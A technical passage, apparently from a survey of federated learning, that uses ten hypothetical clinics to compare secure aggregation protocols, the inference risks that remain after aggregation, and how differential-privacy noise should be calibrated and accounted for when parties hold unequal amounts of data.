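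C does this with Shamir's secret sharing. Suppose its key is 42. C draws a line with height 42 at position 0 and a random slope, say 17, calculating modulo the prime 101. It gives A the height at position 1, which is 59, and B the height at position 2, which is 76. Two points determine a line, so A and B can together recover the 42. One point alone reveals nothing about the key, because a line through it could have any height at position 0. To require more than two shares, a party uses a curve of higher degree.

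If C was only slow, its upload of 87 could arrive after the server has reconstructed its masks. The server could then calculate 87 + 85 + 30 = 202, and so C's update, 2. To prevent this, each party adds another mask of its own and splits that into shares as well. The other parties reveal their shares of a party's key if it drops out, or their shares of this extra mask if its upload arrives, but never both.

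The number of shares needed depends on how many parties might collude with the server. If three of ten clinics might collude, Bonawitz and colleagues' rule requires seven shares. The protocol can then still finish if up to three clinics drop out, and the colluders see only the sum of at least four other clinics' uploads.

### Weighted averages and rounding

The masks hide a plain sum, but the parties usually want an average weighted by record counts. Bonawitz and colleagues have each party multiply its update by its record count $n_k$ and submit the product together with the count. The server gets two sums and divides one by the other:

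$$\frac{\sum_k n_k\,g_k}{\sum_k n_k}.$$

In the one-parameter model, the clinics' products add up to 5,500 × 1 + 8 × 550 × 2 + 100 × 10 = 15,300 and their counts to 10,000. Dividing the first sum by the second gives 1.53, as before. Other corrections also work if the server can compute them from sums. For FedNova, which divides each update by the party's number of local steps $\tau_k$, the parties could submit $n_k$, $n_k\tau_k$ and $n_k\Delta_k/\tau_k$.

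Real updates are decimals, so the parties first round them to multiples of a small step. Suppose every parameter changes by at most 1 in a round, and the clinics round to the nearest 1/65,536 before multiplying by their counts. The weighted sum lies within 655 million steps of zero, so it fits in a 32-bit number. A sum outside the range would wrap around to a wrong value, so the clinics must agree on limits in advance. The error in the average is at most half a step, or 0.000008.

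The masks cancel exactly, so only this rounding can reduce accuracy. *DisAgg* (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, 2026) found negligible effects on the model when the range was at least $2^{32}$, and *OPA* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2024) reports no loss of accuracy on several datasets.

### What a record count discloses

If the clinics don't mind publishing their record counts, each can multiply its update by its known weight and leave the count out of its upload. But when the model concerns one disease, a clinic's record count is the number of its patients with that disease. If the count rises from 100 to 101 in the week that a neighbour went there, the neighbour probably has the disease. An attacker can also use published counts to find the clinic where each record is mixed with the fewest others. Differential privacy under the replace-one rule does not protect the count, because replacing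 a record doesn't change the number of records.

If the counts are secret, the server cannot check them. Wu and colleagues' test for exaggerated counts would no longer work, because it needs each party's own update. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022), which describes a project among pharmaceutical companies, notes that secure aggregation also makes it harder to measure how much each party contributes. The secrecy is also incomplete, because the server still learns the total count and might guess a clinic's size from its training time.

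### What the protocol costs

Each of $n$ parties sends and receives about $256(7n-4)$ bits of keys and shares per round, in addition to its masked update. For ten clinics that is 2 kilobytes each, which is trivial compared with the 6.7 megabytes of the digit-recognition network in the first section. Bonawitz and colleagues calculated that 1,024 parties, each uploading a million 16-bit numbers, would need 1.73 times the traffic of unprotected uploads.

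Dropouts add to the server's computing time because it has to regenerate every mask that a missing party shared with a remaining one. In their prototype, with 500 parties and 100,000 numbers per update, the server needed 2 seconds of computing if everyone stayed and 62 seconds if 10% dropped out. Network delays also slow training. In *SMPAI*, Mugunthan, Byrd and colleagues simulated three rounds of training with 50 parties, which took 34 seconds when the parties were all in New York City and 211 seconds when they were spread around the world.

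Masking between every pair of parties adds a lot of overhead when there are many thousands of them. *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* reduced this by having each party exchange masks with only a few others, but the parties still had to wait for one another. If ten phones per second report to the server, gathering 10,000 takes over 15 minutes, and the first phones may have disconnected by then.

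*Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues at Google, 2024) introduces a protocol that removes the wait. Each party sends a single message whenever it is ready. Suppose A, B and C encrypt their updates by adding the keys 31, 58 and 90, which gives 35, 65 and 92 modulo 100. The server adds these, also modulo 100, and gets 92. Each party's message also contains its key, encrypted so that the server can add the keys but only a separate committee can decrypt the result. The committee decrypts the sum of the keys, 79, and the server subtracts it from 92 to get 13, the sum of the updates. In the real scheme, a short key protects a long update, so the committee's work does not grow with the size of the model. The parties must trust that most of the committee is honest and does not collude with the server.

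To send 100,000 numbers (400 kilobytes at four bytes each), a party uploads less than 500 kilobytes, and the server spends 0.4 seconds per party. *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) adds a proof that the server has combined the messages correctly. For 8 million parties, the proof is smaller than 60 kilobytes and takes under a second to check. The paper also closes a gap in Willow's security proof concerning parties that build their message out of other parties' encrypted keys.

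Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou's protocol also needs one message per party, and took less than a second of server time in their tests. Mehmood and colleagues instead have a small committee of parties add up secret shares of the updates. They report that this is 4.6 times as fast as Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou's protocol for 100,000 phones with updates of 100,000 numbers each. These gains matter for phones, but ten clinics that are nearly always online could use the 2017 protocol with almost no overhead.

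### Homomorphic encryption and isolated hardware

Additively homomorphic encryption lets the server add numbers that it cannot read. In Paillier's scheme, the public key is a product $N$ of two secret primes, and the encryption of $x$ is

$$E(x)=(1+N)^x\,r^N \bmod N^2$$

for a random $r$. Multiplying $E(x)$ by $E(y)$ adds the exponents and gives an encryption of $x+y$. Only someone who knows the primes can decrypt it.

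Security depends on who holds the decryption key. *Enhancing Cryptographic Collaborative Learning with Differential Privacy* (Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann, 2026) describes a basic arrangement in which all parties hold the key and the server does not. This gives more privacy than masks because the server never sees even the average. But a single clinic that colluded with the server could decrypt everyone's uploads. The clinics can prevent this by splitting the key so that several must cooperate to decrypt. Bonawitz and colleagues object that for Paillier's scheme this requires either a trusted outsider or a resource-intensive protocol.

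The encrypted numbers are also large. With a 2,048-bit $N$, each takes 512 bytes, so 100,000 parameters encrypted one by one take up 51 megabytes. Packing 60 parameters into each encrypted number reduces this to about 0.85 megabytes.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) relies on hardware instead. It is a part of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted, so that even the computer's owner should not be able to read it. When the server loads the averaging program, the chip computes a fingerprint of the code, then signs the fingerprint and a new public key with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. Each party checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with that of the published code, and encrypts its update with the public key. The program decrypts the updates inside the chip and releases only the average.

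The parties must therefore trust the manufacturer, the chip's design and whoever inspected the code. This is risky because researchers have broken such chips several times. In 2018, for example, the Foreshadow attack extracted the signing keys of Intel's version. Besides adding updates, a TEE could compare them, reject suspicious ones or check record counts, which a server can't easily do with masked uploads.

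| Method | Whom the parties must trust | What the server learns | Upload for 100,000 parameters | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise masks | Enough of the other parties not to collude with the server | The sum | 0.4 MB, plus 2 kB for ten parties | Seconds, but a minute or more with many dropouts |
| Willow | Most of a committee | The sum | Under 0.5 MB | 0.4 seconds per party at the server |
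| Paillier encryption | The holders of the decryption key | Nothing, if the parties decrypt | 0.85 MB packed, 51 MB unpacked | High, with a large exponentiation for each encrypted number |
| TEE | The chip's maker and the code's inspectors | Whatever the code releases | 0.4 MB | Close to that of plain averaging |

Pairwise masks look like the best choice for the ten clinics, unless the clinics want to check one another's updates. A server that cheats can weaken the protection the masks provide.

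### What the sum still reveals

Masks protect the individual uploads. *Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020) tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs, using an attacker who saw one party's parameters and guessed which records it had trained on. When the parameters were unmasked, about 61–70% of the records the attacker identified as training data were correct. With masked parameters, the figure was about 50%, no better than chance.

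Secure aggregation still reveals the sum to the server, which is roughly what each clinic already sees. Attacks that work from an average, such as the recovery of short texts by Shrikanth and colleagues, therefore remain possible, and colluding parties can still subtract their own updates from the sum.

A sum hides a party's upload poorly if that upload dominates it, as the largest clinic's does when every clinic makes a full local pass. The clinics could reduce its share by capping its weight or by all taking the same number of local steps.

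Even without a dominant party, a sum of large updates can reveal a lot. Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, treated the other parties' updates as noise that hides one party's update. They asked how well an honest-but-curious server could tell, from one sum, which of two candidate updates $x$ and $x'$ the party had sent. When there are many parties, the noise is close to a bell curve, and the answer depends on

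$$\Delta=\sqrt{(x-x')^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-x')},$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how the others' sum varies. This is the distance between the two candidates in standard deviations of the noise, taking all parameters together. A server that balances its two kinds of error makes each with probability $\Phi(-\Delta/2)$.

Each parameter gives the server more information about an update, while each additional party adds noise. If an update can be any vector up to a certain length, $\Delta$ for the most distinguishable pair is at least $2\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of other parties. Hiding an update well therefore requires many more parties than parameters, and there are almost never that many. For ten clinics and the 5,569-parameter network of the previous section, the bound is about 50, although the bell curve is only a rough approximation with nine other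 clinics.

Ngo and colleagues tested this on census records spread evenly over 100 parties, using a model with 210 parameters and the sum of 60 to 90 updates from the first round. Both error rates could be as low as 0.5% at the same time, and going from 60 parties to 90 made little difference. On handwritten digits, with 7,850 parameters, the server did even better.

These results are weaker than the paper's title suggests. The server chose between two whole updates, which the researchers had picked from 5,000 simulated ones because they were especially easy to tell apart. It also learned what the other parties' updates look like by simulating 25,000 of them with data from the same population. The experiment rules out a general guarantee but does not show that a server can tell whether one patient's record was in the data.

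The same formula gives a rough estimate of how visible a single record would be. Suppose the clinics take one full-batch step, and the attacker knows a patient's record and exactly how gradients vary in the population. For a typical record, the distance is then about $\sqrt{d/N}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $N$ is the number of records in the sum. With 5,569 parameters, the distance is 7.5 in the smallest clinic's own gradient and 0.75 in the sum over all 10,000 records. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the attacker would detect nearly every member from the clinic's gradient and about 6% from the sum. But with 100 times as many parameters, the distance in the sum would also be 7.5. A real attacker would do worse, because it could not know exactly how the gradients of so many parameters vary.

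Recent work treats the released result as a separate risk. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) combines secure aggregation with a membership test on the patterns the institutions publish. The test flags a donor as a likely participant if the patterns fit that donor's data unusually well.

### Comparing sums from different rounds

The server can learn more if the set of parties changes between rounds. Suppose all ten clinics take part in one round of the one-parameter model and the smallest misses the next. The total count falls from 10,000 to 9,900, so the server learns that the missing clinic's size is exactly 100. With a learning rate of 0.001, the weighted sum of gradients falls from 15,300 to about 14,285. Dividing the difference by 100 gives 10.15, close to the clinic's true gradient of 10. With a learning rate of 0.1, the same calculation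 gives 25.1 because the other clinics' gradients change more between the rounds. Subtraction is therefore most accurate when the model changes slowly, for example late in training.

The server can do this statistically over many rounds with many different sets of parties. Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023), in *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, showed that simple linear models can infer properties of a particular party's data from such sums. They separated out only the features of the updates useful for the inference. For membership inference, this worked better than trying to recover each party's whole update.

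The remedy is to have the same parties in every round. In the pharmaceutical project, an attacker might still learn that some company had used a particular compound, but *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* argues that the attacker could not tell which one if every company took part every time. Outside knowledge could still identify the party, for instance if only one of ten clinics treats children. If a clinic drops out, the clinics can withhold the incomplete sum and repeat the round. Phones come and go too often for that, but the server could assign them to fixed groups that only take part together. Subtracting one round's sum from another's would then reveal at most the sum for a group.

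## Calibrating noise when parties hold unequal amounts of data

Secure aggregation still reveals the sum of the updates. To limit what anyone can learn from that sum, the parties or the server can use differential privacy, adding random noise in proportion to the sum's sensitivity (the most that one protected unit can change it). When parties hold unequal amounts of data, the averaging weights strongly affect the sensitivity. The amount of noise also depends on whether the guarantee protects a record or a whole party, and on who adds it.

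### Protecting a record or a whole party

Party-level DP suits phones because the data on one phone usually belongs to one person. A clinic holds records of many people, and its participation is often public, so the ten clinics would probably choose record-level DP. They would then lose the protection that party-level DP offers against property inference.

Record-level DP gives weaker protection to patients with several records. Capano and colleagues cite a standard conversion: if a person contributes at most $z$ records, $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-DP for records implies $(z\varepsilon,\,ze^{z\varepsilon}\delta)$-DP for the person. With $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, a patient with three records gets $\varepsilon=1.5$ and $\delta=0.00013$. For all 100 records at the smallest clinic, the conversion gives $\varepsilon=50$, which is effectively no protection. The clinics could merge each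 patient's visits into one record, but a patient who attends two clinics would still have two records.

Researchers often overlook this choice. Capano and colleagues reviewed 22 methods that combine cryptography with DP, and only 27% of them protect everything a user contributes.

### Sensitivity under each weighting

Suppose each party sends one gradient, computed at the shared parameters, and clips each record's gradient to a length of at most $G$. Replacing one record at party $k$ then changes that party's average gradient by at most $2G/n_k$. The server multiplies the change by the party's weight $p_k$, so the sensitivity of the weighted average is

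$$\Delta_{\text{record}}=2G\,\max_k\frac{p_k}{n_k}.$$

With proportional weights, $p_k/n_k$ is $1/n$ for every party, so the sensitivity is $2G/n$. With equal weights, it is $2G/(m\,n_{\min})$, where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest party. For the ten clinics, the sensitivities are $2G/10{,}000$ and $2G/1{,}000$, so equal weights require ten times as much noise.

The smallest clinic causes most of this increase. Under equal weights, one record at the largest clinic can change the average by at most $2G/55{,}000$, so the noise is 55 times what its patients need. Without the smallest clinic, an equal average over the other nine would have a sensitivity of $2G/4{,}950$, about a fifth of the original but still twice that of a proportional average over the same nine.

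Proportional weights require the least noise. Any choice of weights adds up to 1, so $\sum_k n_k(p_k/n_k)=1$, and the largest ratio $p_k/n_k$ is at least $1/n$.

For party-level DP, each party clips its whole update to a length of at most $C$. Adding or removing party $k$'s update then changes the weighted sum by at most $p_kC$, so

$$\Delta_{\text{party}}=C\,\max_k p_k.$$

This is $0.55C$ with proportional weights and $0.1C$ with equal ones, so proportional weights now need 5.5 times as much noise. Protecting against replacement instead of removal would double both figures. Proportional weights are therefore better for protecting records, and equal weights for protecting parties.

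The record-level formula does not carry over to FedAvg with several local steps. One record affects the first step and therefore the parameters at which the party computes all its later gradients. Clipping the update to $C$ still bounds the record's effect, but only by $2Cp_k$, the same bound as for replacing the whole party. Clinics that want record-level DP with little noise should therefore use FedSGD or add noise at every local step.

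### Capped weights

*Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017) combines party-level DP with capped weights, the compromise between proportional and equal weights described earlier. With a cap of $\kappa$ records, party $k$ has weight $\min(n_k,\kappa)/S$, where $S=\sum_k\min(n_k,\kappa)$ is the total number of records after capping. When some parties are below the cap and others above it, the sensitivity is $2G/S$ for a record and $C\kappa/S$ for a party.

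| Weights | Sensitivity to one record | Sensitivity to one party |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.00020 G | 0.55 C |
| Capped at 1,000 records | 0.00036 G | 0.18 C |
| Capped at 550 records | 0.00040 G | 0.11 C |
| Equal | 0.00200 G | 0.10 C |

For the ten clinics, a cap of 550 records is nearly as good as equal weights for protecting a clinic, and it needs only a fifth as much noise to protect a record.

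*Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* points out that when the server picks parties at random, their number varies between rounds, which affects the sensitivity of an average. If the server divides by the total weight of the parties it picked, removing one party changes both the sum and the divisor. Dividing by the expected total weight keeps the divisor fixed. The ten clinics could avoid the problem by all taking part in every round.

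Even with the best weights, party-level DP is impractical for ten clinics. At $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, the Gaussian mechanism needs noise of about 7.03 times the sensitivity, which with equal weights is $0.70C$ on every parameter. In the 5,569-parameter network from earlier sections, the noise vector would be about $52C$ long, while the average update is at most $C$ long. Reducing the noise to length $C$ would take about 525 equally weighted parties. This is consistent with the results of Melis and colleagues, who tried and failed to train with party-level DP among up to 30 parties. Record-level noise with proportional weights would be only about $0.1G$ long. These figures are for a single round, and the same guarantee over many rounds requires more noise in each.

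### Who adds the noise

In the simplest arrangement, a trusted server adds noise once, to the average. With proportional weights and record-level DP, the noise needs a standard deviation of $2aG/n$, where $a$ is the required ratio of noise to sensitivity (7.03 in the example). The guarantee does not protect against the server, which receives every gradient before adding the noise.

If the parties don't trust the server or one another, each can add enough noise to protect its own upload. Party $k$'s gradient has a sensitivity of $2G/n_k$, so its noise has a standard deviation of $2aG/n_k$. With independent noise and proportional weights, the variance of the noise in the average is

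$$\sum_{k=1}^m\Big(\frac{n_k}{n}\Big)^2\Big(\frac{2aG}{n_k}\Big)^2=m\Big(\frac{2aG}{n}\Big)^2.$$

The $n_k$ cancel, so every party adds the same amount of noise to the average. However unequally the data is divided, the combined noise has a standard deviation exactly $\sqrt m$ times that of the noise a trusted server would add, or about 3.16 times for the ten clinics.

The largest clinic might then prefer to work alone. To release its own gradient, it would need noise of $2aG/5{,}500$, but the average of all ten has noise of about $2aG/3{,}162$, 1.74 times as much. The weights that minimise the noise are proportional to $n_k^2$, which would give the largest clinic 92.6% of the total. The average would still have less sampling error than the largest clinic's own gradient.

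The next table gives the noise in the average for the ten clinics, divided by $a$. The party-level figures are for adding or removing a party.

| Who adds the noise | Record, proportional | Record, equal | Party, proportional | Party, equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trusted server | 0.00020 G | 0.00200 G | 0.55 C | 0.10 C |
| Each party alone | 0.00063 G | 0.00225 G | 0.57 C | 0.32 C |

Trusting the server hardly reduces the noise in the two middle columns, because one clinic accounts for most of the total in each. With equal weights, protecting a record at the smallest clinic takes by far the most noise. With proportional weights, the largest clinic contributes most of the party-level noise because of its weight.

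The parties can also produce the noise jointly, which avoids both the trusted server and the extra factor of $\sqrt m$. Each party adds noise with $1/\sqrt m$ of the required standard deviation to its weighted gradient. Secure aggregation then reveals only the sum, in which the noise variances add up to the required total. Capano and colleagues found that most of the methods they reviewed have the parties add partial noise this way, probably because it adds little overhead.

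Each party knows its own share of the partial noise and can subtract it, which weakens the protection. If only $h$ of the $m$ parties are sure to be honest, every share must be larger by a factor of $\sqrt{m/h}$. The ten clinics need 20% more noise if seven are honest. If a clinic trusts only itself, the factor is $\sqrt{10}$, the same as when each clinic adds its noise alone. A dishonest clinic could also leave out its noise, and the masks would hide this.

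*Distributed Learning without Distress* (Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues, 2018) instead generates the noise inside a secure computation, a cryptographic protocol that lets parties compute a joint result without seeing one another's inputs. No party learns the noise, so the full amount remains even if all parties but one collude. This requires more computation and communication than adding up masked uploads. Capano and colleagues describe a less demanding option, in which a separate server generates the noise but never sees both the noise and the noisy result. They estimate that this would add about 10% to the running time of federated training, but the parties must trust the server not to share the noise with anyone who sees the result.

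### Bounds set by the smallest party

*Multiparty Differential Privacy via Aggregation of Locally Trained Classifiers* (Pathak, Rane and Raj, 2010) introduced the first method for several parties, which sets the noise level by the size of the smallest party's dataset. Each party fully trains a logistic regression on its own records. The parties then average their parameters once, with equal weights, and add noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve. The noise has scale $2/(n_{\min}\lambda\varepsilon)$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of records the smallest party holds and $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty on large parameters.

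The protocol also hides which party holds the least data. Each party draws noise suited to the size of its own dataset. An outside curator prepares an encrypted list with a 1 for the smallest party and a 0 for every other, without knowing which party is which. The parties multiply their noise by these encrypted numbers and add the results, which leaves only the smallest party's noise. In a test on census data, the resulting model came close to the best one when the parties held fairly similar amounts of data.

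This is more noise than necessary. Replacing one record changes a party's parameters by at most $2/(n_k\lambda)$, but averaging over $m$ parties divides that change by $m$. Jayaraman and colleagues used this to reduce the noise scale to $2G/(m\,n_{\min}\lambda\varepsilon)$. In their example, with 100 parties of 500 records each, the scale falls from 0.8 to 0.008.

They also gave a version for gradients. The parties combine their gradients in a secure computation in every round and add Gaussian noise once, with variance

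$$\sigma^2=\frac{8G^2T\ln(1/\delta)}{m^2n_{\min}^2\varepsilon^2}$$

for $T$ rounds. The sensitivity behind this formula is the one for equal weights, $2G/(m\,n_{\min})$. In the same example, Jayaraman and colleagues list the gradient noise as 0.00057 for 100 rounds. Their own formula gives about 0.0030 at the $\delta$ of 0.001 they used in their experiments, because the listed figure leaves out a factor of $2\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}$. Adding the noise jointly still reduces it to a tenth of what separate noise would give, since the listed figure for separate noise omits the same factor.

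Averaging once has another cost. Jayaraman and colleagues' bound on the excess risk (how far the trained model's average loss lies above the lowest achievable loss) is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n_{\min}^2}\left(m^2+\frac{d^2\ln^2(d/\delta)}{m^2\varepsilon^2}+\frac{d\ln(d/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and $\delta$ is now the chance that the bound fails. The $m^2$ term does not depend on $\varepsilon$, so it remains even without any noise. It reflects the error from splitting the data and averaging only at the end. The bound for the gradient method has no such term, and in the main it is proportional to $d\ln(1/\delta)/(m\,n_{\min}\varepsilon)^2$.

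The experiments used parties of equal size. In a network-attack detection task with 1,000 parties of 50 records each, the gradient method's accuracy was within about 0.0001 of that of training without noise. Equal sizes make $m\,n_{\min}$ equal to $n$, so the experiments could not show how much accuracy is lost by basing the noise on the smallest party. For the ten clinics, $m\,n_{\min}$ is only 1,000, while $n$ is 10,000.

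Kang, Liu and Wang addressed this in their 2019 paper by using proportional weights. Their noise variance is

$$\sigma^2=c\,\frac{G^2T\ln(1/\delta)}{n^2\varepsilon^2}$$

for some constant $c$, and their bound on the excess risk is of order $d\,G^2\ln(n)\ln(1/\delta)/(n^2\varepsilon^2)$. In both, $n$ replaces $m\,n_{\min}$. For the ten clinics, this would reduce the standard deviation of the noise to about a tenth, and the bound on the excess risk to about a hundredth, apart from constants and logarithms. The two bounds also measure the risk against different objectives, since one method averages the loss over parties and the other over records.

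Kang and colleagues compared their method with the earlier one using logistic regression on five datasets of 699 to 70,000 records, divided among 2 to 32 parties. They set $\varepsilon$ between 0.01 and 0.25. In one series of tests, they split the parties into two groups and gave each party in one group up to nine times as much data as each party in the other (up to five times on the two smallest datasets). The two methods were about equally accurate when all parties held the same amount of data. As the amounts became more unequal, the accuracy of their method stayed steady, while that of the earlier method fell quickly or fluctuated sharply.

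This roughly agrees with the sensitivities. If the two groups had the same number of parties, a size ratio of nine would make $n$ five times as large as $m\,n_{\min}$, so the earlier method would need five times as much noise. For the ten clinics, it would need ten times as much.

### Gaps in the 2019 proof

The algorithm that Kang and colleagues tested is not the one their proof covers. In the algorithm, each party takes $T$ local steps, adding noise $z_t$ to its gradient at step $t$, and the server averages the parameters once at the end. The proof instead treats each step as a single release of

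$$\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}\big(g_k(w_t)+z_t\big)=\frac1n\sum_i\nabla\ell_i(w_t)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on record $i$, and all parties use the same parameters $w_t$. The objections below come from comparing this proof with the algorithm, not from a published critique.

The noise term has no index for the party, so it can be read in two ways. If each party draws its own noise, averaging shrinks it, and the variance of the averaged noise is $\sigma^2\sum_k(n_k/n)^2$ instead of $\sigma^2$. The standard deviation would be only 57% of what the proof requires for the ten clinics, and only 18% for 32 parties of equal size. If all parties use the same noise, averaging does not shrink it, but every party knows it and can subtract it. After one step, the server could also subtract one party's upload from another's, which would cancel the shared noise and reveal the exact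 difference between their gradients.

A second problem is that the sensitivity of $2G/n$ is correct only for the first step. The parties start from the same parameters, but after that step their parameters differ, and they compute gradients at different points. Changing one record at a party then affects every later gradient there, including those of its other records.

The possible size of this error depends on the loss. If the loss isn't assumed to be convex, the worst-case change can double at each step under the learning rate in Kang and colleagues' accuracy theorems. After about 13 steps, the only limit on the change for the largest clinic comes from the maximum gradient length, $G$, which allows a change 5,500 times as large as the one in the proof. Convex losses, such as those in the experiments, can't produce this doubling. The final model might still satisfy the stated guarantee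 in some convex cases, but the proof does not establish this.

The bound also does not protect uploads from the server. For that, the smallest clinic's upload would need noise proportional to $1/100$, but it gets noise proportional to $1/10{,}000$, a hundredth as much. Kang and colleagues call the server a trusted third party, so this is a limit of their guarantee rather than an error. Clinics that don't trust the server would need another way to hide their uploads.

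The accuracy bound has a similar gap, because its proof analyses ordinary gradient descent on the pooled objective. In the earlier example with two parties of equal size, averaging once at the end gives $w=0$, where the average loss is 1, while the lowest possible average loss is 0.75. The excess risk is therefore 0.25 however many records the parties have, but the bound falls to zero as $n$ grows.

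The experiments can't settle whether the guarantee holds. They measured accuracy, which usually improves when there is too little noise.

The noise formula does hold for FedSGD, a simpler algorithm, if a trusted server or a secure computation adds the noise once per round. All gradients then come from the same parameters, and the noise does not shrink. The argument for proportional weights therefore holds in this setting, but not for the local training that Kang and colleagues used. Clinics that want to average only once could extend Jayaraman and colleagues' method to proportional weights. The sensitivity of the average would then be $2G/(n\lambda)$, a tenth of the figure for equal weights.

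Kang and colleagues published a journal version in 2021, with Ben Niu as an additional author. In its abstract, they still say that the weights improve both the noise bound and the excess risk, and that the method nearly matches training on pooled data. They do not mention a correction there.

### Noise that cancels in the sum

Parties can add enough noise to protect their own uploads and still have most of it cancel in the average. *Distributed Differentially Private Computation of Functions with Correlated Noise* (Imtiaz, Mohammadi and Sarwate, 2019) does this with a method called CAPE. Suppose three clinics draw the random numbers 5, −1 and 2. Secure aggregation reveals their sum, 6, so the mean is 2. Each clinic subtracts the mean from its own number, giving 3, −3 and 0. These sum to zero, so they cancel in the average. The clinics can prepare this noise in advance because it does not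 depend on their data.

Each clinic also adds a smaller amount of independent noise. If $\tau$ is the standard deviation a clinic would need on its own, the part that cancels has variance $(1-1/m)\tau^2$ and the independent part $\tau^2/m$, which add up to $\tau^2$. Only the independent part remains in the average, with a standard deviation of $\tau/m$ instead of $\tau/\sqrt m$. A trusted server would add the same amount if all parties had equal amounts of data.

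The uploads are less well protected than they would be with independent noise of the same size. The server sees both a clinic's upload and the sum of all uploads, and the noise in each has a standard deviation of $\tau$, so it gets two nearly independent measurements of the same record. By direct calculation, ten clinics would need about 35% more noise to make up for this, and 49% more if three of them colluded with the server. Imtiaz and colleagues allow for up to three colluders among ten, but their formula implies only about 14% more noise. It treats the colluders' random numbers as unknown to the server, although the colluders could share them. Even with 49% more noise in the uploads, the average would have less than half as much noise as it would if each clinic added its noise independently.

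Unequal sizes can remove the advantage. If the parties average with equal weights, the ratio of the noise variance to that of a trusted server with the pooled records is

$$H=\frac{n^2}{m^3}\sum_k\frac1{n_k^2}.$$

For the ten clinics, $H$ is 12.6, so the standard deviation is 3.56 times as large, even before the correction for the second measurement, compared with only 3.16 times for independent noise with proportional weights. Each clinic can fix this by multiplying its gradient by its record count before adding noise. Replacing a record then changes any clinic's product by at most $2G$, so all clinics need the same amount of noise, and the method works as it does for equal sizes.

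### Combining predictions instead of parameters

Parties can also combine their models' predictions. In *Learning Privately from Multiparty Data* (Hamm, Cao and Belkin, 2016), a trusted organisation collects the parties' models and uses them to label a separate set of unlabelled examples. It then trains a new model on these labels, adds noise to the parameters and publishes the result. The parties can use different kinds of model, including decision trees, whose parameters can't be averaged.

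The method provides party-level DP, because replacing all of a party's records changes at most one vote on each example. Majority voting would still be too sensitive, because one party could reverse all the labels if the other parties were evenly split on every example. The sensitivity would then be $2/\lambda$ however many parties there are. Hamm and colleagues instead use the share of votes for each label, which one party can change by at most $1/m$. This reduces the sensitivity to $2/(m\lambda)$. Weighting the votes by record counts would make the sensitivity depend on the largest party again, and for the ten clinics it would be 5.5 times as high.

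Hamm and colleagues tested the method on recognising physical activities from phone sensors, with 1,000 parties holding six examples each. Training on the pooled data gave about 90% accuracy, and the parties' own models averaged 47%. Without noise, vote shares gave 76% and averaging the parameters gave 67%. With noise, both methods beat the parties' own models down to an $\varepsilon$ of about 1, while majority voting was useless at 10. In a test on network attacks with 20,000 parties, vote shares did nearly as well as training on the pooled data without privacy protection, down to an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.1.

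The clinics would also need unlabelled examples from similar patients, which are private too. Protecting one of these as well adds less than 1% to the noise with ten clinics and 1,000 examples. The number of parties has a much larger effect. For the same $\lambda$ and $\varepsilon$, ten clinics would need 100 times as much noise as the 1,000 parties in the phone test, so vote shares would not make party-level DP practical for them.

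## How clipping and noise affect convergence over many rounds

The noise levels in the previous section protect a single release, but training releases a new average in every round, and each average depends on the same records. An observer who collects 100 noisy averages can cancel out much of the noise by combining them. To keep the same guarantee over the whole run, the clinics must add more noise in each round than they would for a single release.

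### Adding up the privacy loss

The privacy loss of an output $o$ is the logarithm of how much likelier $o$ is with one dataset than with its neighbour:

$$Z=\ln\frac{\Pr[M(D)=o]}{\Pr[M(D')=o]}.$$

If a procedure adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to a quantity with sensitivity $\Delta$, then $Z$ also follows a bell curve, with a mean of at most $\rho=\Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$ and a variance of twice the mean. When each round uses fresh noise, the losses add up, and so do their means and variances. After $T$ rounds,

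$$\rho=\frac{T\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Bun and Steinke turned this into a general definition, zero-concentrated DP (zCDP), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016). A procedure satisfies $\rho$-zCDP if, for every $\alpha>1$, the average of $e^{(\alpha-1)Z}$ is at most $e^{(\alpha-1)\alpha\rho}$, which is the value for a bell curve with mean $\rho$ and variance $2\rho$. The values of $\rho$ still add up when later rounds depend on earlier outputs, as they do in training. Jayaraman and colleagues use the standard conversion to the usual guarantee:

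$$\varepsilon=\rho+2\sqrt{\rho\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

Suppose the ten clinics want $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$ for a run of 100 rounds. Solving the equation gives $\rho=0.0208$, so the noise in each round must be $\sqrt{100/(2\times0.0208)}$, or about 49 times the sensitivity. If the clinics instead split $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ evenly over the rounds and applied the classical rule to each, they would need noise of 572 times the sensitivity.

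Even 49 is higher than necessary, because the conversion to $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ is slightly loose. Together, 100 Gaussian releases reveal exactly as much as one release with ten times the sensitivity. Applying the sharper Gaussian condition from the first section to that single release gives about 37. *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Auddy, Peng and Paul, 2026) uses this exact accounting, known as Gaussian DP. The calculations below use 49.

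The clinics must fix the number of rounds in advance because the noise depends on it. Jayaraman and colleagues show that after $t$ of $T$ planned rounds, the parties have used about $\varepsilon\sqrt{t/T}$ of their privacy budget $\varepsilon$. Clinics that stopped after 25 rounds would have used only 0.5, but they would have added twice as much noise as if they had planned for 25 rounds from the start.

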